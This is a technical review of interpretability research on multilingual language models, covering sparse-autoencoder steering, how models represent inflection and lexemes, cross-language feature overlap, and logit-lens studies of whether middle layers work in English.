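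*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares two JumpReLU SAEs at each of several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two have the same architecture and settings, but the team trained one on English Wikipedia and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. The team selected 2.1 billion tokens for each version, but trained every SAE on only about 123 million (30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens), which is under 6 million per language in the multilingual version.

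The test was steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs to change its output. For each language, the team averaged the SAE's feature activations over text in that language and subtracted the average over the other languages. They added a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model translated English sentences. The prompt was in one language, and the steering was meant to produce output in another. The table shows results for the layers where steering worked best. SpBLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and COMET is a neural network's estimate of translation quality.

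| Model and layer | SAE training text | Output in the intended language (%) | SpBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54.4 | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | English | 52.2 | 24.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | 21 languages | 24.3 | 19.7 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | English | 21.7 | 18.9 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 21 languages | 58.2 | 16.1 | 66.3 |
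| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | English | 62.1 | 12.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 57.0 | 22.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | English | 60.9 | 21.0 | 71.6 |

Multilingual training improved COMET scores in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. But in Llama, the English-only SAEs produced the intended language more often at both layers. On a summarisation test at layer 15, they did so in 44.5% of cases, against 30.5% for the multilingual SAEs. These results only partly support the team's conclusion that multilingual SAEs consistently do better on both language accuracy and quality. The team infers that multilingual training produces richer shared structure and cleaner signals for each language, while English-only training leaves both weak. The scores have no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

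Steering is also an indirect test of sharing, because it depends on how well the features separate languages. An SAE could separate them well while using different features for every translation. Comparing which features are active on parallel sentences in the two kinds of SAE would test sharing more directly.

The results show that an English-only SAE can represent much of the difference between languages that it hardly saw in training. Steering with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the same Llama model, produced the intended language in only 0.1% of cases at layer 15. The team suggests that English-heavy training data and the design of the SAEs contributed to this. Yet their own SAE, trained only on English Wikipedia, reached 60.9% at that layer. The main cause of Llama Scope's failure must therefore be something other than English-heavy data, such as its architecture or training settings,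 or how well they suit this way of steering.

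## Word forms and grammatical categories

"Dogs" can join two quite different groups of words. Grouping by lexeme puts it with "dog", "Dog" and, more loosely, "doggy". Grouping by inflection puts it with "cats", "houses" and other plurals. Both groupings could exist in one model if its state at a noun is roughly a sum of a lexeme part and a form part:

$$x_{\text{dogs}}=v_{\text{DOG}}+p,\qquad x_{\text{cats}}=v_{\text{CAT}}+p$$

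A component along $v_{\text{DOG}}$ then responds to "dog" and "dogs", and one along $p$ responds to "dogs" and "cats".

Researchers have found components that group words by lexeme and others that group them by grammatical category. The Gemma feature for "short" and "SHORT" groups by lexeme. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which studies single neurons rather than SAE features, has an example of each kind. One neuron is active before forms of "be" in any language, and another is active on plurals across languages, such as "EVs" and the Russian *sinimi*. The paper describes the second as a neuron for plural nouns, but *sinimi* is a form of the adjective "deep blue", so the neuron may respond to plural endings more generally.

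Some components group words by both grammatical category and meaning. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the embedding table of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and found several features for plural nouns, each limited to one area of meaning. One covers people ("men", "women", "children"), another covers objects ("balloons", "lamps", "trucks"), and a third covers art, learning and religion ("poems", "scholars", "monks").

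### Nearly duplicate tokens

The simplest form variants are separate tokens for the same word, such as "now", "Now" and " now". Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, counted tokens that differ only in capitals, a space or a plural *-s*. These near duplicates made up 35% of Llama 2's vocabulary, 43% of GPT-4's and 46% of Claude 2.1's.

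To test how well a model could learn that two tokens are equivalent, researchers gave each of 16,000 tokens an artificial twin and chose between the twins at random throughout the training text. The twins are perfect synonyms, with the constant log-ratio that the theory of word vectors assumes. After training, their input embeddings had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and higher for frequent tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on language-understanding tasks using only one twin of each pair, and it did equally well on text written with the other. However, the model needed about 17% more data to predict text as well as a model without twins.

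Real near duplicates are less alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4. When Schäfer and colleagues merged them into single tokens, the model predicted text only as well as if it had trained on 5–10% less data. The differences between the tokens carry information. For example, the capitalized "Now" often opens a sentence, and "he" without a leading space can be the end of "breathe".

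*Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) cites an earlier finding that capitalisation variants receive unrelated representations. That seems too strong for these models, where the variants have a cosine similarity of 0.4. Independent random vectors of 768 numbers, the size used here, would typically have a similarity within 0.04 of zero. Part of the 0.4 could still come from a component common to the whole vocabulary, which raises the similarity of every pair. The models were also small, with about 100 million parameters, and trained only on English books.

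### Assembling a word from its pieces

Other word forms are split into several tokens. In Pythia's vocabulary, "uphold" is one token, but "upholds" is "up" followed by "holds", and "SAY" is "SA" followed by "Y". The embedding table has no entry for "upholds", so no feature of the table can group it with "uphold". The model first has to combine the pieces, which researchers call detokenization.

In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues ran multi-token words through language models and tested whether a single hidden state contained the whole word. They could recover the word from the hidden state of its last token in the early to middle layers. They proposed that models have a soft "inner lexicon", in which several vectors combine to form a word and a word may be stored in more than one layer. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) then showed that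 part of how models combine tokens into words can be seen in their weights, without running them on any text.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the steps by which Llama 2 7B reconstructs a word from its pieces. They fed the model 8,933 English words that its tokenizer represents as single tokens, both intact and split into two pieces. They scored each split by the cosine similarity between the state at the last piece and the state for the intact word, measured near the end of the model. The splits "po|or" and "err|or" have the same last piece, but the model reconstructs "poor" well (0.91) and "error" badly (0.48).

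The researchers then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Copying the output of the second layer's attention from successful splits into failed ones with the same last piece moved the state 53% of the way to the successful word. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", copying the attention output had almost no effect (1%), but copying the output of that layer's MLP moved the state 53% of the way. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines the two. In the twelve models they studied, this happened within the first 6–30% of layers.

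One of their examples also suggests that the model doesn't simply add an ending to a stem. Splitting "advanced" as "ad|vanced" gives nearly the same predictions as the intact word. But when the word is split between stem and ending, as "advance|d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word. The study covers only words that also exist as single tokens, so rare inflected forms may behave differently.

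### Inflection as an offset

In the sum at the start of this section, the same vector $p$ leads from "dog" to "dogs" and from "cat" to "cats". *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization* (2022) estimates such a vector by subtracting the average singular vector from the average plural vector. A noun's shift should be close to this average difference if its singular and plural are used in the same way as those of other nouns. The shift from "glass" to "glasses" should be further from the average because "glasses" often means spectacles.

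Park and colleagues gave a more general definition in 2023, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates. Let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be two tokens that differ only in a concept $W$, such as singular and plural. The concept has a linear representation $\bar\gamma_W$ if, for every such pair,

$$u_{y_1}-u_{y_0}=\alpha\,\bar\gamma_W,\qquad \alpha>0$$

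The direction has to be the same for every pair, but the length $\alpha$ can vary. A constant offset is the special case where all the lengths are equal.

In their merging experiment, Schäfer and colleagues directly tested constant offsets on the input side. After merging near duplicates, they added one learned vector to the embedding of every token that had been capitalised, and did the same for spaces and plurals. The table gives the resulting perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). Figures are comparable only within a row.

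| Difference between the tokens | Separate embeddings | Merged | Merged, with a shared vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 21.80 | 22.14 | 21.92 |
| Capitals | 21.50 | 21.87 | 21.45 |
| Plural *-s* | 21.56 | 21.82 | 21.59 |
| All of these (three vectors) | 20.99 | 22.08 | 21.15 |

For each difference alone, the shared vector did about as well as separate embeddings. A single vector for "plural" is therefore nearly enough for the model's input, although the small gap in the last row was statistically significant.

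*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier research on word vectors found offsets more accurate for inflection, as in "walk" and "walked", than for derivation, which makes new words such as "walker". The paper uses a more flexible approximation, $x_{\text{new}}\approx Ax+b$, which reduces to a constant offset when $A$ is the identity matrix. Linear maps of this kind approximate morphological relations in transformers very well.

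A constant offset is also distinct from a direction that a classifier can use to detect the form, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues. Suppose a state has two coordinates, where the plural adds 1 to the first and the choice of lexeme changes only the second. The offset and the best classifier direction are both $(1,0)$. Now suppose that changing the lexeme by one unit also adds 1 to the first coordinate. The plural offset is still $(1,0)$, but the classifier has to ignore lexeme changes along $(1,1)$, so its direction becomes $(1,-1)$, 45 degrees away. For the same reason, the encoder and decoder vectors of a plural feature in an SAE can differ even if the encoder detects the plural perfectly and the decoder reproduces its offset perfectly.

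### Reading lexeme and inflection at each layer

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers to recover a word's lexeme and inflection from every layer of 25 models. They used annotated sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. When the tokenizer split a word into pieces, they used the model's hidden state at the last piece. For English, a linear classifier identified inflection with about 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy throughout the network. Accuracy for the lexeme began at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth. The fall was steepest in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25.

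These results do not establish that early layers group "walk" with "walked" and later ones no longer do, because the classifier predicted lexemes about as well as it predicted random labels. In a control in the same study, Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label, trained the same classifier on those labels, and subtracted its accuracy from that on the real task. The difference was close to zero for lexemes, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection.

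A classifier can predict a form's random label only if it saw that form in training. The classifier predicted these labels about as accurately as it predicted lexemes, so it could have learned "walk" and "walked" as separate entries with the same label. The high early accuracy shows that the model's state identifies the word form, and the later decline shows that the form becomes harder to read from that state. Neither result shows whether the forms of a lexeme are close together. Testing the classifier on forms missing from its training data would come closer to showing this.

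Li and Subramani also changed inflections by adding the difference between the average states of two forms, for instance *-ing* minus *-ed*. In most models, a moderate amount was enough to change their classifier's answer. But a large enough amount will always change the answer of a linear classifier that separates the two averages. The test provides some evidence of how compact the inflection direction is, but it doesn't show which words the model would write.

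### From a plural noun to a plural verb

Subject–verb agreement gives a test that does involve the output, because English verbs have to match the number of their subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov used 367 verb pairs such as "is" and "are", and combined their log-ratios into a score $B$ for how strongly a model prefers singular verbs. They then took pairs of prompts such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". In the plural prompt, they gave one feature at the noun the value it has in the singular prompt. The strength of the effect is the share of the difference in preference that this removes:

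$$\frac{B(\text{plural, feature changed})-B(\text{plural})}{B(\text{singular})-B(\text{plural})}$$

For prompts of this type, the most effective embedding feature had a strength of 0.64 in Pythia-70M, 0.56 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.46 in Llama 3.1 8B. Making a singular noun plural in the same way gave strengths of 0.21, 0.26 and 0.69, respectively. The two larger models each had one dominant plural feature, while Pythia had several.

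Across all three models and three types of sentence, nearly all the embedding features that affected verbs were active on plurals, and only one was active on singulars. The researchers conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, but the SAE could produce this pattern even if the model had no default. If a model represents number symmetrically, with singular nouns at $n-p$ and plural nouns at $n+p$, an SAE can reconstruct both using a noun feature along $n-p$ and a plural feature along $2p$. Singular nouns then need one feature and plurals need two, which takes fewer active features on average than the reverse if singulars are more common. The unequal effects of adding and removing the plural feature in Pythia and Gemma are better evidence for a default in the model itself, though the inequality is reversed in Llama.

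Forcing a feature on can change a choice that the model doesn't normally use the feature to make. The researchers found that a feature in Pythia's fifth layer strongly promoted plural verbs when they forced it on at the end of a prompt such as "The dogs that the woman sees". In normal runs, its activation depended on the number of the noun inside the relative clause ("woman"), not that of the main subject ("dogs"), so the model doesn't use it to choose the main verb.

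### Grammatical features shared by many languages

Agreement in English can't show whether a plural feature is specific to English or represents plurals in general. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined this question in Llama-3-8B, whose training text is more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. The study used those 23 languages for both models, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. It included only grammatical concepts with annotations in at least six languages, such as number, gender, tense, case and polarity (whether something is negated).

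They selected features as follows:

1. They trained an SAE for each model on the residual stream at layer 16, halfway through, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.
2. For each concept in each language, they trained a linear classifier on annotated sentences. Its input was the sum of the layer-16 states at all the sentence's tokens.
3. They estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier's score, by multiplying the change in the feature's activation between two contrasting inputs by the slope of the score with respect to that activation. Because the slope can vary along the way, they summed over ten points between the inputs.
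4. They kept the 32 most influential features for each concept and language, and computed the Jaccard overlap between languages.

The overlap was as high as 50%, which for two lists of 32 means about 21 features in common. It was higher for concepts that many languages have, such as number. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Most features mattered in only a few languages, but a handful mattered in nearly all. Aya and Llama gave similar results with few exceptions, so this kind of sharing doesn't seem to require a balanced mixture of training languages.

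Each shared feature is a single component, unlike the fastText axes. The features come from an SAE trained mostly on English, so the link between languages probably comes from the model.

Brinkmann and colleagues set features to zero to test how much the classifiers depended on them. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was among the top 32 for a concept in at least two languages. Removing the multilingual features lowered the classifiers' average accuracy for Llama to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it nearly as much, to 64%. The definition favours this result, because a feature with a strong effect in every language is more likely than a weak one to reach the top 32 in several.

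The features are also fairly specific to their concepts, since the sets for different concepts overlapped by 13.9% on average. Masculine gender and singular number overlapped much more, by 40.6%, which makes sense because words such as the French *il* ("he") express both.

### Changing grammar during translation

To test whether such features affect what a model writes, the researchers had it translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they changed a single feature. For number, tense and gender, they chose the multilingual feature with the clearest activation pattern. They left gender out for Turkish, which doesn't mark it. At the last token position of each generation step, they set the feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation. They kept the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the reconstruction error didn't affect the result.

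They generated 64 translations in each setting, with and without the intervention, and used the earlier classifiers to check whether the target concept had changed. Intervening on one feature was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, in several languages. The classifications for the other concepts usually stayed the same. For some concepts, one feature was often not enough.

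The method needed a lot of adjustment because the best multiple depended on the concept and the language, and large multiples sometimes made the model repeat a token endlessly. Some features with a strong effect on a classifier had little effect on the model's writing. The classifiers also judged the outcome in the main test, although the researchers printed translations of ordinary sentences that show the grammar change.

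### When two languages have different grammar

English and Chinese share some grammatical patterns and differ in others, so researchers can compare the parts of a model that handle each kind. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a pattern that works the same way in both languages. After "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, largely the same attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) completed the pattern in both languages, with the same roles. Some detected the repeated name, some suppressed it and others copied the remaining one. How often each head was active in English correlated at 0.72 with how often it was active in Chinese, compared with 0.48 for an unrelated English task.

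The English GPT-2 and a Chinese model of the same design, which were trained separately, also had similar circuits for this task. Similar algorithms can therefore arise even when the languages are learned separately. In BLOOM, however, the same attention heads perform the task in both languages.

For a difference in grammar, the team used the past tense. English changes the verb in "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked", and Chinese doesn't. They tested 62 verbs in Qwen2-0.5B, a small model trained with a strong focus on both languages, and found separate heads for the two kinds of word group:

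- Copy heads promote the verb from the earlier sentence in all its forms, together with synonyms, antonyms and words with similar spelling. Removing them lowered the correct verb by about 142 ranks in English, and lowered verbs by about 202 ranks in Chinese.
- Past-tense heads promote past-tense words in general, such as "was" and "were", whatever the verb. They also promote Chinese verbs with 了, which marks a completed action. Removing them raised English present-tense verbs by about 83 ranks but barely changed the Chinese results.

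Qwen's copy heads group words mainly by lexeme, and its past-tense heads group them by inflection. The past-tense heads contribute mostly in English, even though the group they promote includes Chinese words.

The MLPs in the last four layers also matter much more for English than for Chinese. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, the share of English prompts where the model's top prediction was the correct past-tense verb fell from 58% to 18%. In Chinese, the share fell from about 25% to 24%, a difference of roughly one verb. The comparison is less sensitive than these figures suggest, because the Chinese share started low and had less room to fall.

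In one English example, the correct answer was "visited". Without the late MLPs, "visit", "visits" and two Chinese words for "visit", 参观 and 访问, moved to the top of the model's predictions. The model had already narrowed its prediction to the right meaning, and the late layers selected among the word's forms and translations.

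## How much is shared across languages, layer by layer

If a model's late layers determine whether it outputs "visit" or 参观, the layers before them should have similar activations for a text and its translation. Researchers can check this directly by running both texts through the model and counting the sparse features that are active on both.

### Counting the features in common

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of features active on two texts at the same layer. The usual score for the pair is the Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union:

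$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose an English sentence and its French translation each activate 15 features and have 8 in common. Together they activate 22 different features, so their overlap is 8/22, or 0.36. Two unrelated sentences that share 3 of their 15 features have an overlap of 3/27, or 0.11.

These scores can make the overlap look smaller than it is. If both sets are the same size, a score of $J$ means that they share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of each set's features, so 0.36 corresponds to 53%. Sets of different sizes can't reach 1. If one text activates 10 features and the other 20, the score is at most 0.5, which it reaches when the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

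Some features are active on almost any text, so an overlap means little without a baseline from unrelated texts. The score also ignores how strongly a feature is active, so a feature that is barely active in Greek counts as fully shared, while one just below its threshold counts as absent. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that any analysis of an SAE's features misses the part of a state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Two translations could differ greatly in that part without lowering the overlap.

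### English, French and Chinese in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how much the active features in Claude 3.5 Haiku overlap across languages. They used features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of the model's MLPs from sparse features, each of which can write to several later layers. They had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. They then computed the overlap for each paragraph, layer and pair of languages. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

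Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more widely shared. This is consistent with early layers assembling words from tokens, which differ between languages, and the last layers having to pick a token in the right language.

Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. The difference was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. Shared spelling can't explain the overlap between those languages, so these pairs are more informative. But the comparison covers only two models, and each needs its own dictionary of features, so some of the difference could come from the dictionaries. Translations by a language model may also follow the original more closely than a human translator's would, which would raise the overlap in both models.

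Anthropic summarised this work for general readers by saying that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages". The overlap supports the claim that many features are shared, but interventions are needed to determine whether the model uses them to compute its answer.

### Why longer texts overlap more

When Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, returned to these measurements, they noticed that the overlap between translations increases with the length of the text. That could be a flaw in the score. Suppose that some features have a 1% chance of activating at any token, whatever the text is about. The probability $q$ that such a feature is active somewhere in the text is about 0.10 for 10 tokens and 0.87 for 200. For two independent texts, the overlap among these features is roughly

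$$\frac{q^2}{1-(1-q)^2}=\frac{q}{2-q}$$

which rises from 0.05 to 0.76 with no common meaning at all. Features that track position in the text could have a similar effect.

The other possibility is that the model builds a fuller representation as it reads, and that this representation is more alike across languages. To separate the two possibilities, Jermyn and Gurnee compared single sentences from paired English and French paragraphs. Last sentences are no longer than first sentences on average, so accidental activations should affect both equally, but the last sentences overlapped more between the two languages.

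The same comparison on unrelated paragraphs gave the reverse result, with less overlap between last sentences than between first ones. This counts against position features as the explanation, since a feature for "late in the text" would make unrelated last sentences more alike. First sentences may share features for the opening of a text, which would explain part of their higher baseline. But translated first sentences would share those features too, and they still overlapped less than translated last sentences.

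The post describes its results as preliminary, like those shared in a lab meeting, and it tests only English and French. Even so, the length effect makes overlap figures hard to compare between studies that use texts of different lengths. It also suggests that a word on its own, or at the start of a text, may activate fewer shared features than the same word well into a paragraph.

### Changing script, wording and language separately

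Translating a sentence from English into Russian changes the language, the alphabet and the wording at once. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) separates these changes by using Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet to the other without loss.

The test set has 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an English paraphrase of each sentence and translated the paraphrase into Serbian and Russian. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural, which were 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian. Each sentence also has an unrelated partner in the same language and script that is at most three words longer or shorter.

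Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, and used an SAE with 16,384 features at every layer. A text's active set is the set of features active at its last token. At layer 31, it averaged about 22 features. The table gives the overlap between two texts' active sets, averaged over all layers, and the share of each set that this overlap would represent if the sets were the same size.

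| Texts compared | What differs | Mean overlap | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | Script | 0.73 | 84% |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | 77% |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 | 67% |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 56% |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 | 23% |

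An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase therefore share roughly 12 of 22 features, compared with 5 for unrelated sentences. Random sets of 22 features from a dictionary of this size would almost never share even one, so the five that unrelated sentences share must be features that are active on many kinds of sentences.

The differences between rows don't isolate the effects of script, wording and language. Serbian and Russian are closely related, so 0.50 is probably high for two languages with a common script. A translation also always changes the wording, so the third row includes some of what the second row measures.

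The figures also use only the last token of each sentence. The complete sentences that Karne prints end in a full stop, and if most of the others do too, the figures mostly compare features active on the same punctuation mark. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the model's state at the full stop can summarise the sentence. The overlap therefore shows that the model forms similar summaries of a sentence and its translation, but it doesn't show directly that "bridge" and мост activate the same feature when the model processes them.

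Karne compared three ways of representing a text: the last token, the mean over tokens and the maximum over tokens. The last token and the mean gave the same order for the four comparisons, but only the last token clearly separated related texts from unrelated ones. The mean varied erratically from layer to layer, and the maximum gave overlaps close to 1 for everything. The Haiku study counts a feature as active if it is active anywhere in the paragraph, which is closer to a maximum. The two studies can therefore agree on the shape of the curve across layers, but their absolute levels aren't comparable.

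In Gemma, the overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase drops in the first layer or two, climbs to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, and then declines. If the last token is a full stop in both languages, that would explain the initial drop, since the earliest states contain little besides the identity of that token.

Overlap between the two Serbian scripts stays high until a sharp drop near the output, while overlap between Serbian and Russian declines through the second half of the network. Overlap between English paraphrases stays roughly flat. Karne treats the late declines as only suggestive, but they would be expected if the late layers prepare the next token, since the text that follows a Serbian sentence depends on its script, while English paraphrases are all followed by more English.

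### How far the pattern holds

The order of the comparisons and the rough shape of the curves were the same in Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B, although the smallest model's curves were noisier. Figures were lower throughout in Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAEs have a different design. For example, the two Serbian scripts had a mean overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B. In Llama, too, the overlap in meaning peaked in the middle of the network and stayed well above its baseline.

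The pattern held when the SAE allowed more active features and when its dictionary was 16 times as large, at 262,000 features, although the larger dictionary lowered all the overlaps by a similar amount. If the extra features mainly separated translations, overlap between languages should have fallen more than overlap between English paraphrases. The similar drops suggest that splitting by language is not the main effect at this size.

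The same Serbian text takes about 45 tokens per sentence in Cyrillic and 40 in Latin script. The difference in token counts accounts for only about 3% of the sentence-to-sentence variation in overlap between the scripts.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) converted text in non-Latin alphabets to Latin letters and found that Gemma 2 2B's features for the converted text overlapped little with those for the original, and hardly at all with those for English. This seems to contradict Karne's high figure for script, but the paper counted only features associated with particular languages, which are the most likely to depend on script, while Karne counted every active feature. Text converted this way is also rare in ordinary writing, whereas Serbians use both of their alphabets.

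A set of features can overlap heavily across languages even when individual features have gaps. Karne also found that features labelled for a topic often fail to respond to it in Serbian.

### Do the middle layers work in English?

An internal state shared by all languages could still be closer to one of them. Since English dominates most training text, several teams have asked whether models internally translate input into English, process it in English and translate the result back. Most of their evidence comes from applying the logit lens to whole middle-layer states rather than to the directions of single features.

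In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama 2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* ("flower"), for the model to translate. The task doesn't involve English. The researchers chose words for which both the Chinese answer and its English equivalent are single tokens, so they could read off both probabilities at every layer.

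Across the three model sizes, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Then the English word rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the process has three phases:

| Layers | Uncertainty over the next token | Token energy | Leading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits (the maximum is 15) | About 20% | Neither |
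| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Up to 30% | Chinese |

Token energy measures how much of a state $h$ lies in directions that matter for the output. It compares the state's alignment with the unembedding vectors to their alignment with one another:

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\text{mean}_t\,\cos^2(h,u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\,\cos^2(u_s,u_t)}$$

The value stays low while "flower" is the leading word, so most of the state at that point contains something other than an English word ready for output. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent concepts rather than English words, in a space that lies closer to English than to other languages.

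A small calculation shows how a neutral state can look English. Take a concept direction $v$ and a language direction $e$, both of length 1 and at right angles, and suppose that the English word's vector contains more of the concept than the French one's:

$$u_{\text{dog}}=v+4e,\qquad u_{\text{chien}}=0.7v-4e$$

A middle-layer state $h=10v$ has no language component. It gives "dog" a score of 10 and *chien* a score of 7, so the logit lens makes the English word $\exp(3)$, or about 20, times as likely. If a later layer adds the French component $-e$, the scores become 6 and 11, and *chien* wins. The lens shows English first and then French, although the model has translated nothing. The numbers are invented, but Wendler and colleagues offer the same explanation, that English tokens lie closer to the concept because the model saw so much English in training.

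### Models with a different main language

If English leads only because it dominates the training data, then in a model trained mostly on another language, that language should lead instead. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* with Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan-2 (trained mainly on Chinese) and BLOOM (trained on a more even mix of languages).

They first compared the model's hidden states directly, without the logit lens. For 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, they measured the cosine similarity between the states at the last token and subtracted the average similarity of sentences that don't match. Translations were more similar than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers, and the same was true in BLOOM.

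They then used the lens on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese. They assigned each token to a language by comparing how often it occurs in web text in each language, and weighted the results by the probabilities the lens gave the tokens. The middle layers looked English even for Chinese text in the English-dominated models, and Chinese even for English text in Baichuan-2. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, and its nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning.

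I find BLOOM the most informative case because its middle-layer states are similar for translations, yet don't resemble words of any one language. A model can therefore have shared representations that don't resemble English words. Baichuan-2 shows that the bias towards one language depends on the training data.

Harrasse and colleagues varied the English share of the training data more systematically, from 20% to 90%. They identified a set of features for each language and measured the percentage that also belonged to the English set. This percentage rose from about 77% to 84% as the English share grew. With 20% English, the other languages shared more features with one another (89% on average) than with English. Jaccard overlaps would be lower than these percentages. With 90% English, Chinese and Arabic shared 86.6% of their features and French and German only 78.1%, which fits poorly with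 the expectation that similar languages share more.

### The case for English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue the stronger claim that models make their main choices of meaning in a space centred on English. They studied open-ended writing rather than single-word answers. Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B, Mixtral-8x22B and Aya-23-35B each wrote 720 sentences, and the researchers used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the model.

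For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, which covers the most languages. Mandarin is a good test because its words can't be mistaken for English ones, unlike the Dutch *water*. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they rarely appeared for prepositions and articles. This may be partly because the test can miss words like the French *du* ("of the"), which have no single English equivalent to look for.

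Schut and colleagues base their second argument on steering. They pushed a model towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector computed from example sentences in one language to its state. Vectors from English sentences worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. They argue that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

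I don't think this follows. A steering vector is a difference, for example between the states for "love" and "hate". If a state is a concept part plus a language part, the language part cancels:

$$(v_{\text{LOVE}}+u_{\text{en}})-(v_{\text{HATE}}+u_{\text{en}})=v_{\text{LOVE}}-v_{\text{HATE}}$$

In theory, the English and French vectors would then be the same. In practice, the model may represent the contrast more strongly or more consistently in English, which makes up most of its training data, and this would give a better vector even in a neutral space. Schut and colleagues found that vectors for one concept were fairly similar across languages, though some difference due to language remained.

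Another of their experiments supports the sum directly. They blended the states for a question about a country's capital in two languages, such as English and Dutch. The models still answered correctly, with accuracy generally between that of the two languages, but the language of the answer changed. The models tended to answer in English, which is about equally consistent with a shared state that leans towards English and with an English state. Circuit evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku also points to shared features with English as the default output.

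### What a vocabulary projection leaves out

The lens can show that a state already contains enough information to identify the right concept, and which language's tokens are nearest to that state. It cannot detect any part of the state at right angles to the unembedding vectors. Later layers can still use that part, and the low token energy in Llama 2 suggests that it is large.

The method also favours words that are single tokens. All of Wendler and colleagues' Chinese test words were single tokens, but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words were. When the task was to repeat a word, the probabilities of Chinese and English rose together, while in the other languages English rose first. Some of the detour through English may therefore come from the vocabulary. Japanese and Chinese also share many characters, so *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*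 (2026) could separate only English from non-English tokens in its study of Japanese. It describes the lens as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

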